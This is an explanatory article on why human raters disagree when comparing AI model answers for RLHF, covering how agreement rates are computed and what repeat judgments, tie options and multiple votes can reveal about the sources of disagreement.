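# Low agreement between raters in AI preference data, and whether it shows that approval is constructed on the spot

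## How people compare model answers, and three explanations of why they disagree

Developers train AI language models partly on people's comparisons of answers. A rater (also called an annotator, labeler or crowdworker) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer trains the model on many thousands of these picks. Two raters judging the same pair often agree only about 60 to 75 percent of the time, while random picks would agree 50 percent of the time. Raters may often find the two answers about equally good, or they may want different things. They may also have no preference until someone asks for one, and form it as they read.

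Suppose a user asks why there are leap years. One model answer explains in two sentences that the Earth takes about 365.24 days to go round the Sun, and that an extra day every four years or so keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. Another is four times as long, with a heading and a list. It gives the same explanation, then covers Julius Caesar's calendar and the rule for century years. It also states flatly that Pope Gregory XIII introduced the modern rule in 1592, when the correct year is 1582, but everything else in it is right. After reading both, one rater, Ruth, picks the short answer and another, Omar, picks the long one.

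### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such picks to change a model's behavior. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that researchers still cite as standard. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

The researchers started from GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the model was trained to imitate those answers. The model then produced several answers to a prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine of them, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs of a preferred answer and a less preferred one. They trained a second model, the reward model, on these pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training pushes the preferred answer's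 score above the other's, so that the gap between two scores represents how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other. In the last step, which involves no raters, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

That single number can't record that Ruth and Omar disagreed. Training moves the scores of the two leap-year answers closer together if the data include both raters' picks, and further apart if they include only one. Usually they include only one. Ouyang and colleagues sent most comparisons to a single contractor because of cost. Whether the leap-year pair teaches the model to be brief or expansive then depends on which rater happened to be assigned it.

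Practice has changed since 2022, but human preference data still consists mostly of pairwise choices, which developers reduce to a winner and a loser before training on them. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes developers buying comparisons from specialist vendors in weekly batches, on contracts where half a million dollars counts as small. Many teams now let AI models do some of the judging, and nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI judgments behind the leading models. As of 2026, he writes, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

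### What raters see, and what developers ask of them

Raters for InstructGPT saw prompts written by other people, usually OpenAI customers, and had to guess what those people wanted. They weren't told, for example, whether a question about leap years came from a child or a historian. They gave each answer a mark for overall quality and then ranked the answers, with ties allowed.

The written instructions defined three qualities. A helpful answer follows the user's intention in clear language and does not ramble. A truthful one contains accurate information and does not mislead, and a harmless one does no physical, psychological or social damage. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even in those evaluations, raters were supposed to choose a much more helpful answer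 over a slightly more truthful one, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

Ruth can cite the general rule in these instructions, because the long answer contains a false date. Omar can cite the exception if some history of the calendar makes an answer "much" more helpful and misdating a papal reform by ten years makes it only "slightly" less truthful. Ruth can reply that the instructions also count overlong answers as unhelpful. Although the guidance is detailed and sensible, raters must still decide whether a little more information is worth a small loss of accuracy.

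Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave raters more discretion, largely letting them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had raters hold their own conversations with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In separate sessions, raters tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The expanded guidance asked raters to check facts and to distrust strong claims and statistics, but the researchers did not expect much checking in practice, so a rater who missed a wrong date in a fluent paragraph would not have been unusual. They also noticed that raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. At first, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80 percent of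 the data.

Some developers have raters compare answers on a scale with a neutral midpoint, so that a rater can call a tie. Others use a scale with an even number of points, which forces the rater to prefer one answer, even if only slightly. Bai and colleagues used an even-numbered scale, discarded comparisons in which the rater had marked the weakest preference, and gave the rest equal weight. Lambert calls the design of these interfaces more an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes in them affect what raters choose.

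### Three ways to explain the split

One explanation is that Ruth and Omar were indifferent. They may have understood both answers and been content with either, because the wrong date and the extra history were too slight to matter to them. They had to choose one, and their choices happened to differ. This explanation doesn't require any difference between the two people, and if they saw the pair again next month, each might well choose the other answer. Close pairs are fairly common. Lambert, for example, reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asked him to choose between two replies with nearly the same content.

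A second possibility is that Ruth and Omar consistently want different things. Ruth likes an answer that stops once it has answered the question, and a false statement spoils a text for her. Omar reads out of curiosity and would accept a wrong date in exchange for three facts he did not know. Each would choose the same way next month, or on another question, such as one about volcanoes. This kind of disagreement between consistent people is called stable heterogeneity. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects real disagreements that could be explained this way. In one, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person, and the raters disagreed about which was better. The researchers read samples of such disagreements and traced most of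 them to matters of taste or vague prompts, and a minority to mistakes. This shows what the raters differed over, but a single disagreement can't show whether a rater who favored the long necklace answer has a lasting taste for long answers.

Stable heterogeneity also covers people who share tastes but read the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater would be consistent, but they would disagree because they were judging different qualities.

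According to the last explanation, Ruth and Omar had no settled view beforehand. Each formed a judgment during the comparison from whatever stood out. Ruth read the short answer first, found it sufficient, and saw the long one as repeating it with extras. Omar noticed the heading, the list and the assured tone, which all suggest an author who knows the subject, and he never thought about the date. Easily noticed features like these are called cues, and a judgment based on them is a constructed judgment. If the answers had been in the opposite order, or the question had been "Which would you trust?" instead of "Which is better?", either rater might have chosen differently. The idea comes from several decades of research on judgment and opinion surveys, which Ghafouri and colleagues apply to RLHF.

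Ordinary slips do not need a separate explanation. Omar may know the date and have skimmed past the error. If such slips are random, they behave much like indifferent picks, and using more raters will average them out. But if raters miss errors more often when the surrounding prose sounds confident, those slips belong with the constructed judgments.

### What it means to say that approval is constructed

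Raters have no preference between two newly written answers until they are asked to compare them. The claim that approval is constructed on the spot is therefore substantive only if it is about the standards raters bring to the comparison. If Ruth has long thought a false detail worse than a missing one, her verdict on a pair of answers is new, but it follows from that older standard. If her approval was constructed, no such standard decided the matter. In that case, she values both accuracy and completeness, as most people do, but had not settled how much weight to give each before she was asked.

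A constructed preference differs from indifference. Omar would refuse a tie if offered one, because he sincerely thinks the long answer is better and can give reasons. But his opinion might not survive a change in the wording or a week's delay. A constructed preference also differs from what survey researchers call a non-attitude, the response of someone who has no view on the question and answers only because an answer is expected. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish the two by the content being rated. A routine greeting from a chatbot gives a rater nothing to have a preference about, so a score for it is likely to be a non-attitude. The leap-year pair raises real considerations that favor different answers, so a rater can construct a preference there.

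Researchers disagree about how far the claim reaches. Ghafouri and colleagues write that in many domains "the preference does not exist before the question", but they are mainly concerned with ambiguous and value-laden cases, and grant that raters probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Lambert goes further in a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. He says that preferences drift during and after labeling and depend on context and framing, so the assumptions that would justify giving each answer a single score essentially fail in RLHF.

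### Why the cause matters

A developer who learns that raters split on the leap-year pair could ask more raters. If raters split because they are indifferent between the two answers, the additional picks will divide about evenly, and the reward model will correctly end up scoring the answers alike.

If Ruth and Omar have different tastes, collecting more picks only shows how many people share each taste. A reward model fitted to all the picks together will then favor the larger group, or a medium-length answer that neither of them asked for. It makes more sense in this case to model raters separately, or at least to record the spread of their judgments. Zhang and colleagues did the latter with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score.

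When raters construct their judgments on the spot, collecting more labels can do harm. If most people favor the longer, more confident answer when they have no time to check it, a hundred raters will establish that tendency more firmly than ten, and the result will look like consensus. Modeling Omar separately would be no better, since it would treat a judgment he might not stand by next week as his personal taste. The question needs to change. Somebody could check the facts before the raters see the answers, or ask about accuracy and usefulness separately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists similar remedies, with length-controlled evaluations for the bias toward long answers, and fact-checking and expert labels for the bias toward confident ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding responses that reflect non-attitudes or giving them less weight.

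These causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the people, and stresses that they interact. For example, cues have more influence when a question is vague, and people with different backgrounds may respond to different cues.

The usual way of collecting data makes it hard to find out which cause explains the disagreement. One label per pair is enough only if the preferences that developers recover do not depend on who gives them or how the question is framed, an assumption described in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). More labels of the same kind may not help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares three cases in which raters split evenly, because of momentary noise, lasting differences between groups of raters, or ties that a forced choice hides. It proves that anonymous forced choices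 look exactly the same in all three cases, so a developer cannot determine from those labels, however many there are, whether to average the disagreement away, personalize the model or ask the raters something else.

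## The reported agreement rates and how they are computed

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier work commonly reports agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent, citing three papers, including those on InstructGPT and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. But such figures come from comparing different people on different material, with different rules for ties, so two rates ten points apart can come from raters who agree equally well.

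### Whose choices the figures compare

The oldest agreement rates are also the lowest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI project, reports that researchers and raters agreed 44 percent of the time on one task and 38 percent on another when picking the best of four texts. Two people choosing at random would agree 25 percent of the time with four texts and 50 percent with two, so these rates aren't directly comparable to those for choices between two answers.

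A year later OpenAI had raters compare two summaries of the same Reddit post. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with one another on 72 percent of shared comparisons in the training data. On one subset, where both summaries came from the same small model, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. When the researchers compared raters' choices with their own, they left out any pair on which either the rater or the researcher was indifferent. They also dismissed the lowest-performing raters as the project went on.

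Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Those raters had passed a screening test based partly on how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff at 75 percent agreement. A second group from the same vendors, who did not take the test, agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time.

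The figure usually quoted for Anthropic's data is 63 percent, which *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives as the agreement between the company's researchers and its raters. The paper also reports a newer, lower figure from 50 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1 percent of the time. With about 1,000 choices, the margin of error is roughly three points, so the agreement is better than chance, but only slightly. The comparison is also demanding, because the Prolific participants were judging replies in other people's conversations, whereas Anthropic's original raters had held the conversations themselves.

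*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had four people judge each of 500 pairs, with "equal" as a third option. It took the majority of the first three as the correct label and tested the fourth person against it. A match earned one point, and if only one of the two labels was "equal", the fourth person earned half a point. The fourth person scored 62.7 percent, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, scored 60.5 percent against the same majority. Agreement with a majority is usually higher than agreement with a single person because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes. In the summarization project, replacing one rater's label with the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

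Some researchers report a chance-corrected figure instead. Zhang and colleagues give a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, which has four raters per response pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They also classify 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs as showing diverging preferences, after setting aside pairs where every rater saw a tie or at most a slight difference. Subtracting these shares from 100 percent does not give the rate at which two raters agree, because a group of four has six chances to disagree. If each of four people independently picks the more popular answer 90 percent of the time, any two of them agree on 82 percent of response pairs, but all four agree on only 66 percent.

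Jin and colleagues report the highest human agreement here. Three PhD students judged 300 pairs of answers in Chinese, with a tie option, and agreed with one another between 76.7 and 80 percent of the time. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports 59 percent agreement for 33 graduate students who judged Anthropic's pairs, also with a tie option. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports about 70 percent consistency between ordinary raters and domain experts.

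| Year | Source | Who is compared with whom | Ties | Raters | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Rater with rater | Option to express indifference | Hired and trained; weakest dismissed | 72% |
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Rater with researcher; researcher with researcher | Left out | As above; one subset | 77%; 73% |
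| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | Tie option; ties dropped before training | Screened, partly for agreement with researchers | 72.6% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Second group with each other | Tie option | Same vendors, no screening | 77.3% |
| 2022 | Anthropic's data, as quoted in *Aligning to Illusions* | Rater with researcher | Even-numbered scale, no tie | Online workers | 63% |
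| 2023 | Bansal and colleagues | Fourth rater with majority of three | Half credit for a one-sided tie | Four per pair | 62.7% |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Rater with rater | Tie option | Four per pair | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Rater with rater | Equal scores make a tie | Three to five per pair | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev | Rater with rater | A tie matches only a tie | Graduate students, two per pair | 59%; weighted kappa 0.40 |
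| 2025 | Jin and colleagues | Rater with rater | Tie option | Three PhD students | 76.7–80% |
| 2026 | *Aligning to Illusions* | New rater with existing label | Forced choice | 50 people from Prolific | 56.1% |

### Taking chance out of the figure

Two raters who tossed coins would agree on half of their forced choices, so a raw agreement of 73 percent makes them sound closer than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ for the agreement to expect if both raters kept their usual rates of choosing each option but chose independently of one another. Then

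κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The numerator of κ is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Suppose Ruth and Omar each pick the left-hand answer half the time. By chance they would both pick left on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of pairs and both pick right on another 25 percent, so *p*ₑ is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to κ = 2*p*ₒ − 1. A raw agreement of 73 percent then gives 0.46, and 63 percent gives 0.26. The ends of the usual range, 60 and 75 percent, become 0.20 and 0.50, so agreement beyond chance is two and a half times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom.

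Kappa corrects only for habits that the option labels capture. If Ruth and Omar each pick the longer answer 80 percent of the time and have nothing else in common, they will both pick the longer one on 64 percent of pairs and both pick the shorter one on 4 percent, for a raw agreement of 68 percent. Kappa is 0.36 if the data record their choices as "left" and "right", with the order shuffled, but zero if the data record them as "longer" and "shorter". Preference data normally record the position or the identity of the answer, so kappa counts a shared habit like this one as real agreement.

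### Four rules for ties, applied to the same labels

The agreement rate depends on how ties are counted. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, raters preferred the first answer 43 percent of the time and the second 37 percent, and had no preference 20 percent of the time. Two raters gave the same judgment on 59 percent of pairs of answers. The rate rises to 81 percent if they are also counted as agreeing whenever at least one of them had no preference.

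Out of every 100 pairs, the two raters picked opposite answers on 19, and one rater picked an answer while the other called a tie on 22. Ties made up 40 of the 200 ratings. Subtracting the 22 one-sided ties leaves 18, which come from 9 pairs that both raters called a tie. Both raters picked the same answer on the remaining 50 pairs. Each rule in the table below is a reasonable way to turn these counts into an agreement rate.

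| Rule for ties | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie matches only another tie | 59% | 36% | 0.36 |
| A one-sided tie earns half credit | 70% | 52% | 0.37 |
| Pairs with any tie drop out | 72% | 50% | 0.45 |
| A tie matches anything | 81% | 68% | 0.40 |

The same set of labels gives an agreement rate anywhere from 59 to 81 percent, depending on the rule used to compute it. Under the third rule, which OpenAI used when it checked raters against researchers, these loosely instructed students look about as consistent as OpenAI's trained staff. Correcting for chance removes most of the spread, but some remains because dropping ties also discards the pairs that people found hardest to separate.

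Weighted kappa handles ties by treating some disagreements as worse than others. Suppose a rating counts as −1 for the first answer, 0 for a tie and 1 for the second answer. With the usual quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between two raters' ratings, so it is 1 when one rater picks an answer and the other calls a tie, and 4 when they pick opposite answers. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. For the students, the observed penalty per 100 pairs is 19 × 4 + 22 × 1 = 98, and chance would produce about 159, so weighted kappa is about 0.38. Dsouza and Kovatchev report 0.40 from the unrounded data.

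For two balanced options, a kappa of 0.268 would correspond to a raw agreement of about 63 percent, and 0.389 to about 69 percent. These percentages are only a rough guide to agreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, since weighted kappa also depends on how far apart the disagreeing raters were.

### Contested pairs, screened raters and easy questions

Deleting the pairs on which raters strongly disagree necessarily raises measured agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev combined each rater's choice and its strength into a five-point scale, and called a pair ambiguous if the two raters were at least three points apart, meaning that one rater found one answer much better and the other rater preferred the other answer. These pairs made up about 13 percent of the data. Removing them raises the strict agreement rate from 59 to 67 percent, the lenient rate from 81 to 93 percent, and weighted kappa from 0.40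 to 0.64.

Selection had the opposite effect on the deleted pairs. Because they were chosen for disagreement, their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters, was −0.99, close to perfect disagreement. Published datasets can also be filtered this way before release. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them to study what the raters disagreed about.

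Screening out raters can raise the agreement rate whether it removes noise or real preferences. Suppose eight of ten raters agree with one another 76 percent of the time, and the other two pick at random, so they agree with anyone half the time. Average agreement across all 45 pairs is 66 percent. Removing the two random pickers raises it to 76 percent and improves the data. But if those two were instead careful readers who liked short answers and happened to agree with the others half the time, removing them would raise the rate by nearly as much, and the dataset would lose a minority preference.

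Screening does not always raise agreement. In InstructGPT, the unscreened group agreed more than the screened one. The screening test selected for agreement with researchers and sensitivity to harmful content, neither of which necessarily makes raters agree with each other about everyday answers. Higher agreement also does not necessarily produce a better reward model. In the summarization project, leaving out the raters with lower agreement did not improve the reward model, and leaving out low-confidence labels made it less accurate.

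Raters who resemble one another may also agree more. The three students in the Chinese study were all native speakers with research interests in computer science. Six AI models that judged the same pairs agreed with one another about 90 to 96 percent of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev, who also found that AI judges agree more than people do, suspect a shared bias and a lack of diversity among the models.

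The choice of pairs matters at least as much as the choice of raters. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two varied samples from one fully trained model. On the easiest, between a summary from a weaker model and one written by a person, they agreed about 80 percent of the time. A test set with equal numbers of both would give 72.5 percent, and one with four easy pairs for every hard one would give 77 percent, with the same people judging by the same standards. (The rate reached about 95 percent when the researchers had discussed the comparisons, but by then their judgments were no longer independent.)

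Anthropic's data may produce low agreement figures partly because many of its pairs contain similar answers. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found many more near-duplicates in Anthropic's dataset than in UltraFeedback, another widely used collection. They also cite earlier work showing that agreement falls as answers get closer in quality. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar quality, but two answers that say nearly the same thing will often be about equally good. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, drew on 65 models of very different sizes and deliberately selected dissimilar answers, so their pairs were probably easier to tell apart.

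### One dataset, two ways of asking

In a study presented at CoMeDi, a 2025 workshop on disagreement in language data, Dsouza and Kovatchev mainly wanted to find out whether disagreement comes from the material, the raters or the form of the task. They took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, half from its helpfulness part and half from its harmlessness part, and had two students label each pair in two formats. In one, a student compared the two answers side by side. In the other, the same student marked each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out the preference from the marks. The students did the two rounds at different times, with the items reshuffled. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

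Agreement was similar in both formats. Preferences inferred from separate scores matched on 54 percent of pairs and direct comparisons on 59 percent, with weighted kappas of 0.38 and 0.40 respectively. The study gives little support to the belief that people judge more reliably when they compare responses side by side, which often leads developers to prefer that format.

The raters mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. Items' disagreement levels in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2, and the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items stay ambiguous however the question is asked, and that disagreement depends more on task design than on the individual item.

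The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. With only two raters per item, whether they disagree sharply is partly luck. Suppose half of all items were contentious, and two raters had a one-in-four chance of disagreeing sharply over each of those. About an eighth of all items would then look ambiguous in each round, and only a quarter of those would look ambiguous again in the next, even if the format had no effect. That is close to what the study found. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.11, so the items seem to matter somewhat. Separating the effect of the format from luck would take more raters per item and a second round in the same format.

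### Whether 60 to 75 percent is a fair summary

The two OpenAI projects are the easiest to compare. Both used hired raters in close contact with the researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues compare their result with the 73 percent from the summarization work. But that work dealt only with summaries, while theirs covered all kinds of requests. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 report the same statistic, but MultiPref's raters compared answers directly and HelpSteer2's scored them separately. If the CoMeDi result carries over, this difference in format does not explain much of the gap between 0.268 and 0.389, and the raters or the pairs are more likely causes.

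The 63 percent for Anthropic's data compares raters with researchers, while the 62.7 percent from Bansal and colleagues compares a rater with a majority, so the match between them is a coincidence. The later study that found 56.1 percent on Anthropic's data used different people, a selection of pairs, and a different standard to match. The drop from 63 percent therefore does not show that raters have become less reliable. Ranking the students' 59 percent as the third-lowest result is not useful, because it would be about 72 percent with ties left out.

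A range of 60 to 75 percent is a fair rough description of how often two people choose the same answer when both have to pick one. Most of the figures fall inside it once the tie rules are made comparable. The range is a poor benchmark for judging a particular dataset, because a team can move its agreement rate most of the way across it by changing the pairs or the treatment of ties. Its limits are also not firm. The PhD students in the Chinese study exceeded 75 percent even with a third option available, and so did InstructGPT's unscreened raters, whose 77.3 percent appears in one of the papers that Jin and colleagues cite for the range.

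## Why one agreement rate fits different kinds of disagreement

The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. At least three very different kinds of groups would each produce that figure.

### Three ways to reach 73 percent

Suppose raters share the same standards but are a little careless. One answer in every pair is better by those standards. Each rater picks it 84 percent of the time and mistakenly picks the worse one the other 16 percent, with mistakes occurring at random and independently of other raters' mistakes. Two raters will both pick the better answer on 0.84 × 0.84 = 70.6 percent of pairs and both pick the worse one on 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6 percent, so they agree on about 73 percent.

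Raters who never slip can have the same agreement rate. If 84 percent of them always choose the longer answer, as Omar did, and 16 percent always choose the shorter one, as Ruth did, the chance that two raters picked at random belong to the same group, and so agree, is again 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16, or about 73 percent. But 84 percent is now a share of people rather than of occasions.

Or suppose that on 46 percent of pairs one answer is so clearly better that everyone picks it, and that on the other 54 percent nobody has a preference. If raters have to choose anyway, they pick at random, so two raters agree on half of those pairs, or 27 percent of the total. Overall agreement is then 46 + 27 = 73 percent.

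Mixtures of these groups fit the figure just as well.

The kind of task doesn't always show which group one has. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) treats disagreement as noise when a task has an observable answer, such as a word count, and as signal when people must draw on their own beliefs, as in spotting sexist language. Comparing two model answers usually involves both. Ruth and Omar could have checked the date, but their views on the length were a matter of taste, and their two picks don't show whether they disagreed about the date or the length.

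### What forced choices leave open

Saravanan and colleagues calculate exactly how much a set of votes on one pair leaves undecided. Their model gives each rater two numbers for that pair. One is the chance that she has no preference. The other, her lean, is the chance that she prefers the long answer minus the chance that she prefers the short one. If Omar would prefer the long answer 90 percent of the time and the short one 10 percent of the time, his lean is 0.8. Both numbers depend on the rater's "type", which means all her lasting traits, including her values, her taste in style and how she reads the instructions.

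Three quantities then describe the whole population of raters on that pair:

- the average direction, μ, is the mean of everyone's leans;
- persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leans from one rater to another;
- non-binary mass, α, is the average chance of having no preference.

If all raters have the same lean, τ is zero however often they contradict one another, because random slips don't count as persistent disagreement.

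When the interface forces a choice, the model has a rater without a preference flip a fair coin. The coin favors neither answer on average, so the share of votes for the long answer is (1 + μ)/2. A vote of 84 to 16 therefore means that μ is 0.68. If every vote is anonymous and comes from a new rater, the votes contain no other information. The theorem says that τ and α can then take any values, zero or above, that satisfy

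α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

With μ at 0.68, the share of raters with no preference (α) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.32. If α is 0, persistent disagreement (τ) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.54. It is 0 if everyone leans the same way and sometimes picks the other answer by mistake, and 0.54 if raters split into two camps with firm, opposing preferences. The same vote would also come from a population in which 68 percent firmly prefer the long answer and 32 percent have no preference, which makes α 0.32 and τ 0.22.

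Suppose a developer wants a test that uses such votes to tell the two camps from the careless raters. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, however many votes the test uses, its error rates for missing camps that exist and reporting camps that don't always add up to 1. A test that never misses a real camp will therefore always report camps when there are none.

### Asking the same rater twice

Repeat agreement provides some of the missing information. A rater with lean *m* picks the long answer with probability (1 + *m*)/2 when forced to choose. If her two judgments are independent, she makes the same choice both times with probability

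((1 + *m*)/2)² + ((1 − *m*)/2)² = (1 + *m*²)/2.

Averaged over raters, *m*² comes to μ² + τ, because the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Repeat agreement is therefore (1 + μ² + τ)/2. Two different raters agree with probability (1 + μ²)/2. Subtracting one from the other leaves τ/2, so

disagreement between raters − disagreement of a rater with herself = τ/2.

The table applies this to 73 percent agreement between raters, with three repeat rates chosen for illustration.

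| Repeat agreement | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement with oneself | τ | Share of disagreement that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 27% | 27% | 0 | None |
| 85% | 27% | 15% | 0.24 | 44% |
| 100% | 27% | 0% | 0.54 | All |

If raters agree with their own earlier judgments 73 percent of the time, they disagree with themselves as often as with each other. Both the careless raters and the coin flippers would produce this result. If raters always agree with their own earlier judgments, every disagreement comes from a lasting difference between raters, as with the two camps.

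A repeat rate of 85 percent means that 12 of the 27 points of disagreement are persistent and 15 are momentary. This would happen, for example, if people were split into camps of about 91 and 9 percent and followed their own camp's taste about 92 percent of the time.

The identity applies to one pair at a time, but a developer can average both sides over a dataset, as long as both rates come from the same pairs and the same pool of raters. If repeats come only from the hardest pairs, repeat agreement will look too low compared with the overall rate. A developer could simply have two people judge each pair and ask one of them to judge it again later. With a thousand pairs, this would measure the gap between the two rates to within about four percentage points.

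Squaring an estimate of μ from a few votes works less well, because chance makes the square too large on average. For a pair whose true split is 84 to 16, using four votes underestimates τ by about 0.13 according to Saravanan and colleagues' formula. That is more than half of the 0.24 in the table.

### What other kinds of data separate

Asking the same raters again doesn't distinguish careless raters from coin flippers, but collecting votes from several raters on each pair does. Careless raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, while coin flippers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on others.

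| What a developer could observe | Shared standards, random slips | Two firm camps | Clear pairs and coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Pairs on which ten new raters all agree | 17% | 17% | 46% |
| Agreement of two particular people over many pairs | 73% for any two | 100% or 0% | 73% for any two |
| Repeat agreement | 73% | 100% | 73% |
| "No preference", if offered | None if raters slip; 32% if they guess when unsure | None | 54% |

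Preference data rarely has ten votes per pair. MultiPref has four, which makes the contrast weaker. An even split would turn up on 11 percent of pairs in the populations that divide 84 to 16, and on 20 percent among the coin flippers. That difference is easy to see over thousands of pairs, but we would learn little about the leap-year answers from four votes on them.

Recording who cast each vote can reveal the camps without any repeats. If Ruth and Omar judge the same fifty pairs, they will agree on all or none of them, depending on whether they share a camp. This works only when the same raters form the minority from one pair to the next. Suppose every rater has a firm opinion on every pair, but the 16 percent in the minority are different people each time, perhaps because the prompts touch on different people's hobbies. Any two raters would then agree on about 73 percent of pairs, just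 like the careless raters, and only repeats would show that their opinions were firm.

A tie option measures α directly, and asking raters to judge the same pair again is a poor substitute. On a pair that splits 84 to 16, a repeat rate of 100 percent rules out indifference, because raters choosing at random would sometimes change their answer. But at a repeat rate of 85 percent, raters could still have no preference up to 30 percent of the time.

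A tie option alone leaves τ uncertain, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's student raters show. They chose ties in 20 percent of ratings, and they made matching picks on 50 pairs in 100 and opposite picks on 19. If they had settled every tie by flipping a coin, they would have disagreed on 34.5 pairs in 100. The average of μ² is 0.50 − 0.19 = 0.31, so τ can be at most 1 − 0.20 − 0.31 = 0.49. Coin flips would account for 10 of the 34.5 points. Lasting differences could explain anywhere from none of the other 24.5, if the students' picks were momentary, to all of them.

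The option also has to be specific about the reason. In Saravanan and colleagues' model, α covers everyone who doesn't state a preference, including people who find the answers equally good, people who refuse to judge and people who think the answers can't be compared. A single "no preference" button measures only the total, so telling these groups apart requires separate buttons.

### When real raters don't fit the model

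The repeat identity assumes that a rater's second judgment is independent of her first, apart from whatever is stable about her. This assumption fails if she remembers her first choice and repeats it to be consistent. If the careless raters, whose true repeat agreement is 73 percent, copy their earlier choice 44 percent of the time, their measured repeat agreement rises to 85 percent, and the identity gives a persistent disagreement of 0.24 where there is none. Asking both times on the same afternoon causes a similar problem, since a rater who is tired or impatient the first time may still be so the second time.

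A longer delay weakens raters' memory of their first choices but gives their opinions time to change. If Omar spends a month correcting dates in an encyclopedia, he may come to prefer the short answer for good reasons, and the identity will count his new opinion as momentary noise. Under the model, repeat agreement also can't be lower than agreement between raters. If a large study found that it was lower, the raters' standards or attention probably shifted between rounds.

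The fair coin is a less realistic assumption. People with no preference may tend to pick the answer on the left, or the one that looks like it took more work. Saravanan and colleagues chose a fair coin to give forced choices the best chance of being informative, and they work out the alternative in an appendix. If the coin has a bias *c*, running from −1 for always picking the short answer to 1 for always picking the long one, we can recover only μ + *c*α from the votes.

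The majority can then choose an answer that nobody prefers. Suppose 16 percent of raters prefer the short leap-year answer and the other 84 percent don't care, but pick the long one when forced. The long answer wins by 84 to 16, although every rater with a preference favors the short one. A developer who doesn't know how indifferent raters tend to choose can't be sure even which answer raters prefer on average, the one thing that anonymous votes were supposed to settle.

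Position bias can also mislead a developer who shows raters the same comparison twice. If some indifferent raters always pick the left-hand answer and others always pick the right-hand one, each will make the same choice both times, and the difference between them will look like a difference in taste. Swapping the answers' positions for the second showing would expose the habit.

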